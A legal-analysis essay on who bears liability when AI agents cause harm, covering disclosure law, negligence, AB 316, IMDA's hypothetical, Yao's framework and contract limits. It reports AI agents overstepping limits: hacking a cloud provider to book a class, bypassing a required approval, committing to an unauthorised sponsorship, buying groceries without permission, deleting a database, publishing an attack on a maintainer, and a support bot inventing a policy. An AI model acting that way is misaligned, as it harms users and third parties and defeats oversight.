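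A mistake by customer support at Cursor, the coding tool whose agent later deleted the PocketOS database, shows how little general familiarity with AI can help. In April 2025, some Cursor customers found that logging in on one device logged them out on another. When one emailed the company, "Sam" replied that this was expected under a new policy of one device per subscription. There was no such policy, and Sam was an AI system. The customer posted the reply online, and other customers said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised and said the company would label AI replies to support emails.

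Cursor's customers were mostly programmers paying for an AI product, yet some still took Sam's answer for company policy. They had little reason to doubt it because, as in *Moffatt*, the answer came from the company itself and concerned its own rules. The incident does not seem to have led to a court ruling.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) likewise state that general awareness of chatbots and agents does not mean that ordinary people recognise one when they encounter it.

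The company's reply will become more persuasive as AI spreads, but only up to a point. By 2030 Elena may assume that any app she uses contains some AI, but she still would not know from that that her accounting app can delete receipts without being asked. If users had to assume the worst about every program, they would have to investigate each one before trusting it, which is the burden *Sanchez* refused to place on consumers.

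### Carelessness that has nothing to do with AI

*Cohen* also shows that a person can be careless without knowing that AI was involved. Schwartz thought another lawyer had found the three cases, so he did not check them. Judge Furman called Schwartz's conduct "certainly negligent" but found no bad faith. A lawyer has to confirm that a case exists, whether it came from a chatbot or a colleague.

Not being told about the AI does not excuse that kind of carelessness, and it shouldn't. If Elena never copied her records, that counts against her just as a missing backup would count against Baude, and a jury could reduce her award for the losses a copy would have prevented.

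The company can ask the jury to blame her for keeping no copy at all, but not for failing to make a special copy on the night of the update, because only someone who knew about the agent would have thought of that. If she did keep a copy, but the app automatically updated it to match the damaged records, she took the ordinary precaution and the hidden agent made it useless.

A jury may also expect more care when more money is at stake. Keeping the only record of a $200,000 renovation in a free app is a larger risk than using the app to track coffee spending.

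### Whether telling the user would have helped

The company might argue that disclosure would have changed nothing because Elena ignores update notices and would have ignored one about an agent too.

This is a good answer to a claim that the company should have warned her, because California does not apply the heeding presumption, which assumes that a plaintiff would have followed a warning. Elena would need evidence that she would have followed one, such as an earlier occasion when she turned off a feature after reading about it. She would also have to show that she could have acted on it. If the app had no setting to switch the agent off, a warning would have helped only if she had then copied her records or moved to another app.

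Evidence that the user would have ignored a notice helps the company much less when it is trying to reduce her award. To do that, the company must prove that she was careless with the information she had. This evidence suggests that she might have been careless in different circumstances, and the law does not reduce damages for carelessness that never happened. She could still argue that the agent's design was defective, since that claim doesn't depend on what she would have read.

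Boeing's records contain a hint that disclosure can matter. After the 2012 simulator tests, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether pilots with "training/knowledge" of MCAS would respond quickly enough, or whether Boeing should assume that some would not. The engineer evidently thought that knowing about MCAS might affect how fast a pilot reacted, though nobody can say whether that knowledge would have prevented either crash.

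### When the deployer was told

A developer may have explained the agent's risks to the business that put it into the app, even if that business told its users nothing. In July 2014, Boeing gave Southwest Airlines a 75-page presentation on 737 MAX training that included two slides about MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the information did not reach Southwest's pilots, and that Boeing later had references to MCAS removed from documents it supplied to airlines.

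A deployer's knowledge cannot show that its users were careless, just as Southwest's knowledge cannot show that its pilots were. The warning may help the developer shift blame to the deployer under the rules on warning an intermediary, but Elena learns nothing from it.

The Southwest slides were also soon out of date, because they described MCAS as it was two years before a redesign expanded what it could do. Developers update their models far more often than Boeing updates its planes, so a deployer could pass on everything the developer told it and still mislead its users. A developer that relies on an old technical document would have to show that the document described the version that caused the loss.

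Telling someone else about the AI can count against the user if that person represents her. The American law of agency generally treats a person as knowing what her human representative learns while acting for her, if it is relevant to the representative's duties. If Elena pays a bookkeeper to manage the app, and the bookkeeper received a clear message about the new agent, the company could argue that Elena had notice too. The same reasoning does not apply to the deployer, because it runs the app on its own behalf and does not represent her.

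### When the user found out and carried on

A user who discovers a hidden AI agent and keeps using it loses much of the legal protection she had while she didn't know about it. Comment n to section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts would have barred her claim if she understood the danger and unreasonably kept using the agent. Most states would now reduce her damages instead.

The company would have to show what the user had found out. On 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing warned airlines in a bulletin that a faulty sensor could cause the nose to be pushed down repeatedly, and directed pilots to the existing procedure. The bulletin listed the alarms pilots might see, but didn't mention that many could go off at once and overwhelm them. It also didn't name MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down. Boeing named it in a separate message to airlines a few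 days later.

The Ethiopian crew flew four months after that, so they had access to more information than the Lion Air crew. According to Ethiopian investigators, the pilots used the switches the bulletin recommended but then could not adjust the stabilizer by hand. Boeing agreed that these pilots were not at fault, which suggests that knowing part of a danger and having a remedy that does not work is not enough to shift the blame to them. But that agreement was part of a settlement and does not bind other companies.

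Elena might receive a similarly incomplete message. If the company wrote that "some customers may notice missing records" and advised her to restart the app, she would know that records might be missing but have no reason to suspect that an agent was still deleting them. Following the company's advice would be reasonable, so the company would have little basis for calling her careless.

### The EU's duty to disclose AI

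Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with AI. The duty falls on the "provider", the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. A business that builds an agent into its app can therefore be a provider even if it uses another company's model. EU lawmakers have postponed some of Article 50's rules on marking AI-generated content, but according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI Generated Content*, the delay does not affect the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI. A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

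The European Commission's guidelines explain how it interprets this duty. They do not bind courts, but regulators are likely to follow them. An agent must disclose that it is AI and whom it is acting for when it deals with people during a task, such as making a booking or negotiating a contract. It should also identify itself as AI to the person instructing it at key steps, including when it asks for authorisation or reports what it has done.

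It is not enough to disclose the use of AI only in the terms and conditions, to call the system an "assistant", or to state that it "uses LLMs" (large language models) without explaining what this means for the user. If those standards applied to Elena's app, paragraph 31 would not meet them.

**Obvious AI.** A provider does not have to disclose AI that would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The Commission says this exception should apply only where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that AI is involved. A coding assistant available only to professional developers can qualify, but a helpdesk chatbot on a public website does not. Cursor would therefore have had trouble relying on the exception for Sam. Its customers were mostly developers, but they were writing to a support address, where people expect to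 reach a person.

Article 50 covers only AI that interacts directly with people, which is its greatest weakness for someone like Elena. The guidelines exclude systems that work in the background and exchange data only with other machines. An agent that cleans up a database overnight and never communicates with the user could fall outside the rule, although it is the hardest kind for her to detect. If the agent sent her a report on what it had deleted and let her respond, it would probably be covered.

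Other EU rules may fill part of this gap. The Commission notes that an AI function may be an essential characteristic of a service, and sellers must disclose such characteristics before a consumer agrees to buy. That would not have helped Elena, because the app had no agent when she signed up. But a 2019 directive on digital content lets a company change a continuing service only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it, and the company tells the consumer clearly. If the change makes the service more than slightly worse, the company must usually give advance notice and let the consumer cancel. An unannounced update that adds an agent able to delete records would be hard to reconcile with those rules.

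### Utah and California

American disclosure laws are narrower, and most concern software that talks to people. The table compares the main rules in Utah and California with Article 50.

| Law | In force | When a company must disclose AI | Expressly lets users sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | August 2026 | When a system interacts directly with people, unless the AI is obvious | No |
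| Utah Artificial Intelligence Policy Act | May 2024, narrowed in May 2025 | When a consumer clearly asks; at the outset for some high-risk advice from licensed professionals | No |
| California bot law | July 2019 | When it would otherwise use a bot to deceive people in order to sell something or influence a vote | No |
| California companion chatbot law | January 2026 | When a reasonable person would mistake a companion chatbot for a human | Yes |

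None of the American rules in the table would have required the company to tell Elena about a silent agent. Utah's general rule helps only a consumer who already suspects AI and asks about it. California's bot law applies only when someone intends to mislead people about the bot's artificial identity, so it would probably not have covered Sam if Cursor had not thought to label it. The companion chatbot law excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service.

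### Whether breaking a disclosure law proves negligence

If a company has broken a safety law, an American court may treat the breach as negligence in itself, a rule called negligence per se. The rule applies only if the law was meant to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect a group that includes the injured person. In California, the breach creates a presumption of negligence, which the company can rebut. Some other states treat it only as evidence of negligence.

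An English case from 1874, *Gorris v. Scott*, is the classic illustration of the first condition. A shipowner carried sheep on deck without the pens that the law required, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. The pens would have saved them, but the owner of the sheep lost the case because the law's purpose was to stop animals from spreading disease.

A company that broke a disclosure law could likewise argue that legislators wanted to stop people from mistaking machines for humans, and that lost tax receipts have as little to do with that purpose as drowned sheep had to do with preventing disease. This argument would probably succeed against Elena, but it is less convincing against a customer who relied on a false answer because she thought a human had written it. The Commission describes the purpose of Article 50 as helping people make informed decisions, avoid relying too much on AI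 and judge how far to trust it, and Sam's problem was close to what this is meant to prevent.

In Europe, a breach of Article 50 of the AI Act might trigger the Product Liability Directive's presumption that a product is defective, but only if Article 50 counts as a mandatory safety rule, which is uncertain. The company would argue that the rule is about honesty rather than safety, and the user would reply that people cannot protect themselves from a system they don't know about.

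American users cannot sue under Article 50, but they may still be able to use it as evidence. A company that labels its agent as AI for customers in Paris but not for those in Los Angeles will struggle to argue that a label was impractical. Even where negligence per se does not apply, a company that broke a duty to disclose its AI would look unreasonable if it blamed users for not realizing they were dealing with one.

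Complying with a disclosure law would not automatically protect a company either. A banner reading "You are interacting with an AI system" satisfies the most basic part of Article 50, but Elena would not have learned from it that her receipts were at risk.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Frankfurt Kurnit. The company behind Elena's app could not escape liability in California by saying that the agent had acted on its own. But the law still allows evidence about other people's fault, so companies there may now have more reason to argue that the user should have known that AI was involved.

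## When the user's agent harms someone else

Elena lost her own receipts, but an agent can also harm someone who never used it. If Claude had deleted a book manuscript that Baude's colleague kept in a shared folder, the colleague could argue that Baude was careless in giving the job to an agent, or that Baude is liable for the agent's mistake even if he was careful, as an employer is for an employee's. No court appears to have published a ruling against an ordinary user of an agent on either ground.

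### Carelessness in delegating

A person may reasonably take a risk with his own files that he should not take with someone else's. The colleague did not choose to use an agent and had no chance to copy his manuscript first, though a short email from Baude would have given him one. But if Baude had no reason to think that correcting page numbers could delete anything, a reasonable person in his position would not have sent that email.

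If the colleague kept no other copy, that would count against him, just as a missing backup would count against Baude.

The rule in *Sanchez* that consumers need not search for defects limits what a manufacturer can hold against its own customer, so it does not settle what Baude owes his colleague. Someone who gives an agent access to other people's files might first have to learn a little more about it, such as whether it can delete those files.

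### Answering for the agent's acts

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This rule would help the colleague because he would not have to show that Baude was careless.

Vicarious liability requires a wrong by another legal person, and Claude is not one. Software owes no duty of care, so it cannot breach one. The American Law Institute's restatement on agency (2006) treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. Calling Claude an "AI agent" therefore does not make its user a principal, the legal term for a person on whose behalf an agent acts.

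The reasons for the rule also fit an ordinary user badly. An employer selects, trains and disciplines its staff, profits from their work and can insure against their mistakes. Baude did not train Claude and could not inspect how it worked. His colleague could fairly reply that Baude, unlike him, at least got some benefit from the agent. But Anthropic benefits too, and it can spread the cost of a rare accident over millions of subscriptions.

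Even when an AI's actions are treated as the defendant's own conduct, the defendant is not automatically liable. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it, but still asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made a similar point about agents on 25 September 2026. He said he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026). Ferguson argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reads the remarks as a warning to companies that describe their agents as independent to avoid liability. Days later, Reuters'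 *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported an industry-wide investigation into possible dangers to consumers.

Read literally, Ferguson's comparison could hurt users, since the user is often the one who tells the tool what to do. It also leaves out the harder case, in which the tool does something nobody told it to do. Brinsa points out that the PocketOS agent broke its written rules but never exceeded its access. Ferguson's remarks are only one official's view, and no statute, rule or court decision backs them.

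### What AB 316 takes away and what it leaves

California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars defendants from arguing "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, it applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI and makes no exception for consumers, so it would cover Baude as well as Anthropic.

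Besides evidence of other people's fault, the section preserves every other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability.

TechNet, a technology industry group, feared that California's AB 316 might impose strict liability for any harm associated with AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection disagreed in its analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025). The committee said the bill left the basis for liability unchanged and removed only a theoretical defence that no one seemed to have used in California. The final text supports the committee's reading, because a claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for liability.

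If the colleague sued him in California, Baude could still argue that

- he took the care that a reasonable person would have taken;
- nobody in his position would have expected a request for page numbers to destroy a manuscript;
- Claude would have deleted the manuscript however he had worded the request; and
- Anthropic, the colleague or both were more to blame.

The second argument is close to the one the statute forbids. A defendant cannot argue "Claude acted on its own, so I am not responsible," but can argue "I had no reason to expect Claude to do that," which is evidence about foreseeability. Judges may have to separate the two when a defendant combines them.

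Foreseeability will usually help the user more than the developer, because the developer has studied how its models fail. Baude knew only what he had learned from the app and the news.

### Singapore's hypothetical case

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), applies the general rules to agents in much more detail. IMDA convened more than 20 people from government, universities, law firms and industry, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. Most of them thought contract law and negligence could deal with many agent accidents, though claimants would have serious trouble proving what went wrong. The paper makes no specific policy recommendations.

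In its main example, Alice uses a personal assistant, sold by Company Y, that can operate a web browser much as a person does. She keeps her phone number and credit card details in a document stored by a cloud company, Z, and gives the assistant a link to it. With each new task, she tells the assistant to ask her before taking any sensitive or high-impact step.

Alice asks her agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent cannot open the document and hacks into Z's servers to get it. The attack causes further downtime and exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers have their identities stolen. In its written reasoning, the agent recognises that such a high-impact step would normally require Alice's permission, but notes that she is asleep and the class may fill up.

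The group thought this was plausible. One member described a real coding agent that needed approval from a head of engineering who was off work in another time zone. The agent bypassed the requirement and released its change.

The group suggested holding Alice to the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", because Company Y sold its agent to the general public. The UK Legal Statement similarly expects less of non-commercial users. Reasonable care might include putting limits in her instructions, which Alice did, and watching the agent work. But the group doubted how much watching the law could demand, since a general-purpose agent might do something unexpected at any moment, and a user who has to stay up until midnight to supervise a booking could make it herself.

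Under Company Y's terms, users remain responsible for whatever the agent does. Z never agreed to those terms, so they cannot by themselves make Alice liable to Z.

On causation, the agent's written reasoning might help Alice if it shows that the agent ignored a clear instruction to ask first, since a better instruction would then probably have made no difference. But the group warned that such reasoning does not always accurately reflect why a model acted as it did.

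Negligence law usually requires that the defendant could have foreseen the type of harm, but not the exact way it happened. The paper's example is a company whose trading agent steals from other people's accounts. The company might not have foreseen theft, but it could have foreseen that a trading agent would lose money, and on one view that meets the foreseeability requirement.

The outcome therefore depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. "Financial loss to someone" is foreseeable from almost any agent that can spend money or use the internet, but an ordinary person booking a class would not expect "a data breach at a storage company." Some members went further and argued that everyone now knows agents are unpredictable, so everyone involved accepts the risk of the unexpected. Under that argument, foreseeability would place almost no limit on Alice's liability. The argument is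 more persuasive against a developer, which can measure how often its model ignores instructions.

Some claims require intention, not just carelessness. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that American hacking laws do not extend easily to agents. The main federal statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally, and Alice intended only to join a class.

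In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide what a person knew about trades made by software. After a technical failure, B2C2's trading program sold one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market rate. The other side could undo the trades only if B2C2 had known of the mistake. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program, found no such knowledge, and held the trades binding. That program followed fixed rules, but an AI agent may take a step that neither its programmer nor its user considered, and then there may be no human knowledge for a court to assess.

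### Negligence and strict liability compared

The group also considered making some parties pay without proof of fault. The table shows how each system might treat the people and companies in Alice's case.

| Party | What reasonable care might have required | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts; disclose remaining weaknesses | Could have to pay |
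| Maker of the browser tool | Perhaps block known harmful sites; the tool itself worked correctly | Unclear |
| Company Y | Test the agent; give users ways to oversee it; disclose risks | Could have to pay |
| Alice | Set sensible limits; perhaps some monitoring | Would probably not have to pay |
| Z | Normal security, which it had | Could claim |
| Z's other customers | Nothing | Could claim |

Under negligence, Z might recover nothing. A court might find that the developer and Company Y were too distant from Z to owe it a duty of care. Even if they owed one, they might have met it. The group accepted that the agent might have hacked the servers even though every party took reasonable care. Z and its customers would then bear the loss, though they had the least to do with it.

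Strict liability would avoid that result. Z could claim compensation from any company in a defined group, and the companies could divide the bill among themselves afterwards. Supporters thought this would spare victims from arguing over the technical question of whether the model, the system around it or the instructions had caused the harm.

Opponents objected that strict liability traditionally applies to dangerous activities and defective products, whose risks have clearer limits. They argued that harm from an agent could spread far beyond its task and leave a company owing damages with no clear limit. They also feared that users would become careless if someone else always paid, and that developers would gain nothing from being careful.

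The last objection is overstated, because developers pay less when their agents cause fewer accidents. The worry about users is stronger, but a strict rule for companies need not shield negligent users from liability. The group discussed several compromises, including capping damages, limiting the rule to high-risk uses, and covering only agents that businesses supply to consumers.

Some members found a model in *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), an English case in which water from a reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Under its rule, someone who brings a dangerous thing onto his land may be liable if it escapes, even if he was careful. An agent that leaves its task to break into a server resembles the escaping water. But the rule would make whoever keeps the dangerous thing liable, and that might be Alice. Other members doubted that an agent counts as dangerous in this sense.

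### Yao's sorting questions

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a method for American courts that is meant to preserve the role of fault. Yao, of Stanford University, borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who studies how people make and carry out plans together. The court would use the agent's log to find the step that did the harm, then ask four questions about it:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
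2. Do the agent's recorded sub-goals and actions connect that goal to the harmful step, as a means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and the permissions it had?
4. Was the step high-risk, and did the agent take it without asking? A step is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects outsiders, has legal consequences or falls outside the user's usual environment.

If the harmful step was a means to the user's goal but the user did not authorise it, Yao would treat the user like someone who hires an independent contractor. A homeowner who orders a fence and leaves the method to the builder is generally not liable if the builder carelessly drops a post on a neighbour's car.

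When an agent replaces the user's goal with a different one, Yao compares it to an employee who abandons a delivery round to visit a friend. In law this is a frolic, and the employer is not liable for accidents on the way. Likewise, the user would not be liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design. The answer to the fourth question establishes whether the agent should have asked for confirmation, but not which of these two categories applies.

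Alice's agent hacked Z to book her class, so the hack was an unauthorised means to her goal. Under Yao's approach, she would be in the homeowner's position.

### The Davos sponsorship

Yao applies the contractor comparison to an incident that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid almost €4,000 to attend.

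A sponsorship is a plausible way into Davos, so Yao classifies it as a means to Heyneman's goal. But a general request for meetings should not authorise a five-figure payment. Yao would consider holding the developer, the tool provider or the deployer responsible if the agent could negotiate and agree to payments with no spending cap and no request for confirmation. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly let the agent make contracts without limits.

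That division of fault seems fair, although a tort claim may not be the businessman's best option. He lost an expected payment, which is pure economic loss, and whether Heyneman owed him the money is mainly a question of contract.

### A contractor can be sued

The comparison with contractors has a serious weakness, because a victim cannot sue an AI agent if the law excuses its user. A neighbour who cannot recover from the homeowner can still sue the builder, who did the damage and may well have insurance.

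Yao assigns responsibility to the developer or deployer, which he likens to someone who gives a contractor dangerous tools and sets no limits on their use. But the contractor rule does not itself make that company liable. The neighbour can recover from a builder by proving that the builder was careless, whereas the victim of an agent has to prove that a company some distance from the accident was careless or sold a defective product. If every company took reasonable care and the loss was purely financial, the victim may have no claim against anyone.

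The rule also has exceptions. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver's brakes failed because a mechanic had repaired them badly. She had no reason to suspect a problem, but the Supreme Court of California held her liable for the collision. It reasoned that cars are so dangerous that an owner cannot escape responsibility for the brakes by hiring someone else to maintain them. Few courts would extend that reasoning to an agent that books classes, but courts might consider it for one that controls a vehicle or machinery. A user held liable would then want to recover the damages from the developer, as the driver could from her mechanic.

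Courts usually distinguish an employee from a contractor by asking whether the hirer has the right to control how the work is done, even if the hirer rarely uses it. Many users can stop an agent at any time and dictate each step, which makes them look like employers. But a lay user could argue that this control means little if she cannot follow what the agent is doing.

The test could also reward inattention, because a user who specifies each step has more control, and so more responsibility, than one who types a single sentence and leaves the agent unattended. Ordinary negligence avoids this problem because it depends on whether the user should have supervised the agent more closely.

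### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the change because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent then published a 1,100-word post attacking him.

At first Shambaugh had nobody to hold responsible. In a follow-up to his first post, he wrote that no one had claimed the agent and estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen took its side (Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). The operator came forward in mid-February but stayed anonymous.

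According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment." He had set the agent up to find projects, submit code and check for replies on a schedule. He said he gave it "very little guidance" day to day, and his messages to it included "Respond how you want." He also said he had neither asked for the post nor read it before publication, and Shambaugh believed him.

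The operator had also given the agent a personality file with instructions to have strong opinions, push back against humans and never "stand down" when it was right, but not to be "an asshole". The file contained none of the usual tricks for defeating a model's safety training.

Under a strict version of the contractor test, this operator might escape liability because he set a broad goal and left the methods almost entirely to the agent. Yao does not excuse him on that basis alone, and asks how much autonomy the operator knowingly granted and whether he ignored warning signs. Those are sensible questions, but they concern negligence, so the contractor comparison does little to help answer them.

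The case against the operator is much stronger than any case against Alice. She told her agent to ask before doing anything serious, while he let his agent publish without review and encouraged it to be combative. He also seems to have been more experienced than an ordinary beginner, since he ran the agent on a separate virtual machine and switched between several companies' models. A reasonable person with his knowledge might well have foreseen that the agent would insult someone.

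His conduct afterwards looks worse. The Decoder reports that he left the agent running for six days after the post appeared. He could hardly call further attacks unforeseeable, and in California, AB 316 would stop him from arguing that the agent had acted by itself.

Shambaugh would still have to prove defamation. The post would have to contain a false statement of fact about him, because harsh opinions are generally not enough. American law also requires at least negligence about whether the statement was true. He would also have to identify the operator. The operator said that using several companies' models had prevented any one company from seeing everything the agent did, which would make it harder to pursue a developer instead.

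### When one party cannot pay

Even a small share of the fault can be expensive for a user if another defendant cannot pay. Suppose Z loses $100,000, and a court accepts that Alice, Company Y and the model developer all owed Z a duty. The jury finds Alice 10 percent at fault for a lapse in her instructions, Company Y 60 percent and the developer 30 percent. Company Y is bankrupt and can pay nothing.

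Under **several liability**, each defendant pays only its own share. Z collects $10,000 from Alice and $30,000 from the developer, and loses the other $60,000.

Under **joint and several liability**, Z can collect the whole $100,000 from any defendant. A defendant who pays more than its share can demand **contribution**, or repayment of the excess, from the others. A claim for contribution from Company Y is worthless, so someone has to absorb its $60,000. Some states divide a missing share among the remaining defendants in proportion to their fault. With Alice at 10 percent and the developer at 30 percent, she would owe another $15,000 and the developer another $45,000.

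| Rule | Alice finally pays | Developer finally pays | Z is left without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $10,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Joint and several; Z collects from the developer; no sharing of Y's part | $10,000 | $90,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several; Z collects from Alice; no sharing of Y's part | $70,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several; Y's part shared by fault | $25,000 | $75,000 | $0 |

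Alice's share of the fault is the same in every row, but she owes anywhere from $10,000 to $70,000. Z would normally pursue the developer first because it has more money. Alice is most exposed if the developer is hard to sue, perhaps because it is abroad, or if the jury clears it and she is the only solvent defendant left.

Florida generally uses several liability, as in *Benavides*. In Texas, a defendant usually owes the whole amount only if it was more than 50 percent responsible, so Alice would owe $10,000 there. California's courts have divided an insolvent defendant's share among the other defendants, which would raise what she owes to $25,000.

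Supporters of joint and several liability argue that an innocent victim should not suffer because one wrongdoer is bankrupt. This is persuasive when the remaining defendant is a large company, but less so when it is someone who wanted to join a class and made a small mistake. IMDA describes a possible solution in which one company, named in advance, must compensate the victim and then recovers what it can from the others. The risk of a bankrupt partner would then fall on a business that could price it or insure against it. Yao accepts that fault-based rules cannot help a victim when the liable party has no money, and thinks compulsory insurance or a no-fault fund would address that problem better.

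## Contract terms, payment rules and no-fault schemes

In February 2025 OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs. The reporter, Geoffrey Fowler, had logged it into an online grocery account but had never given it permission to buy anything (Haykel, 2025, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*). OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before irreversible steps such as payments, but the safeguard failed. A negligence claim for the money would probably have been rejected before any court considered whether OpenAI had been careless.

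### The economic-loss rule

Fowler suffered pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without physical injury or property damage. Tort law often does not compensate such losses, a limit known as the economic-loss rule.

One purpose of the rule is to prevent limitless claims by strangers. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with two cases in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a steamboat's propeller, and a company that had hired the boat could not recover the money it lost while waiting for repairs. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money after relying on a careless audit of a borrower's accounts, but could not recover from the accountants for negligence. Any number of people might rely on one audit, so the accountants could have owed almost any amount.

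The rule also limits disappointed customers to contract claims. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2022), a homeowner sued his bank for carelessly handling his requests to change his loans. The Supreme Court of California rejected the negligence claim because the dispute arose from the mortgage contract. An agent's user nearly always has a contract with the company that runs the app, so a Californian court would probably limit someone like Fowler to claims under OpenAI's terms of use.

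Lost files are a harder case. If a file is property, deleting it is property damage and the economic-loss rule does not apply. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), New York's highest court let an insurance agent sue over electronic records that a company had kept from him, because it saw no good reason to treat them differently from paper records. But in *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire* (2003), the California Court of Appeal held that a business whose database was lost during a software update had not suffered a "direct physical loss".

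Baude would cite *Thyroff* and Anthropic would cite *Ward*, but neither case settles the question, because *Thyroff* was about deliberately withholding someone's records and *Ward* was about the wording of an insurance policy. The EU avoids the problem by listing lost data as a separate kind of damage, but this excludes data used for work.

### What the terms of service leave

Software companies usually offer their products "as is" and disclaim liability in long contracts that customers can't negotiate. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that American courts stopped enforcing similar disclaimers for physical products in the twentieth century but mostly still enforce those for software.

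OpenAI's 2025 terms of use limited its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's consumer terms that year used the same formula but counted only the previous six months' payments. Someone paying $20 a month could claim at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. If Baude had such a subscription and lost files worth $30,000, the Anthropic limit would cover 0.4 percent of his loss.

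Both companies also excluded indirect losses, which OpenAI said included lost data. OpenAI required private arbitration for most disputes with American users unless the user opted out within 30 days. Arbitrators' decisions do not bind courts, which may be one reason there are few rulings on agents.

Consumer law limits how far a company can use its terms to avoid liability. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, a seller of a new product cannot use its terms to escape a product liability claim for personal injury. That would help someone who was burned because her agent mismanaged a heater, but not someone who lost files. California's Civil Code also invalidates terms that excuse a company's own fraud, deliberate injury or violation of law. In 2025 the state's Supreme Court held that this includes terms that only limit damages for deliberate injury. California courts also generally won't enforce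 a release from liability for gross negligence, which means an extreme departure from ordinary care. A deleted syllabus more likely results from ordinary carelessness, and a limit on damages for that can be valid.

British consumers have a more useful right under section 46 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015. A business that supplies digital content must repair or pay for damage the content does to a consumer's device or other digital content, if reasonable care and skill would have prevented it. A contract term that excludes this right does not bind the consumer if the term is unfair. It is unclear whether a cloud-based agent counts as digital content or a service, and whether a person's own documents are protected. The Act also covers only people acting wholly or mainly outside their work, so someone in Baude's position, whose files were for work, would again not be covered.

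Some people think better contracts could settle who is responsible. Hyperdimensional proposes that businesses using agents have AI systems negotiate their terms with developers. A developer would accept more risk for a florist than for a hospital, and in return would be protected from tort claims. The proposal is meant for commercial customers, who might compare offers and buy insurance. It is less attractive for a person who wants an agent to rename photographs, and it needs separate rules for third parties, who never signed the contract.

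### Undoing an order typed by mistake

Companies cannot use their terms to remove every protection. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every US state except New York, protects some people who make mistakes while dealing with an automated system. The act's term for such a system, "electronic agent", covers ordinary online checkouts as well as AI agents.

Imagine that Elena, the nurse from the earlier example, wants ten air filters but types 100 on a shop's website, which takes the order without showing it to her again. Section 10 of the Act lets her cancel because the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* is one state's version. Once she learns of the mistake, she must

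- promptly tell the shop about it and that she did not intend to be bound;
- follow the shop's reasonable instructions for returning or destroying the filters; and
- not have used the filters or benefited from them.

Her carelessness is irrelevant. The shop can protect itself by adding a confirmation screen, which the Act's drafters wanted to encourage. If the screen had shown "100 filters" and she had clicked "Confirm", section 10 would not have helped her.

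Section 10 would not help her either if she had correctly asked her own AI agent for ten filters and it had ordered 100. The section gives this right only for an error made by an individual, and here the software made the error. The order would normally bind her, because the Act treats what a person's software does for her as her own act. A user who types the wrong number herself therefore has more protection than one whose agent enters the wrong number. The drafters assumed, reasonably in 1999, that a sale would have a person at one end and a machine at the other.

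Elena could still rely on the general law of mistake. A court may release a buyer from a contract if the seller had reason to know about the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A shop might have reason to question an order for 100 filters from a small house, but not an order for 12.

### Why a careless cardholder pays only $50

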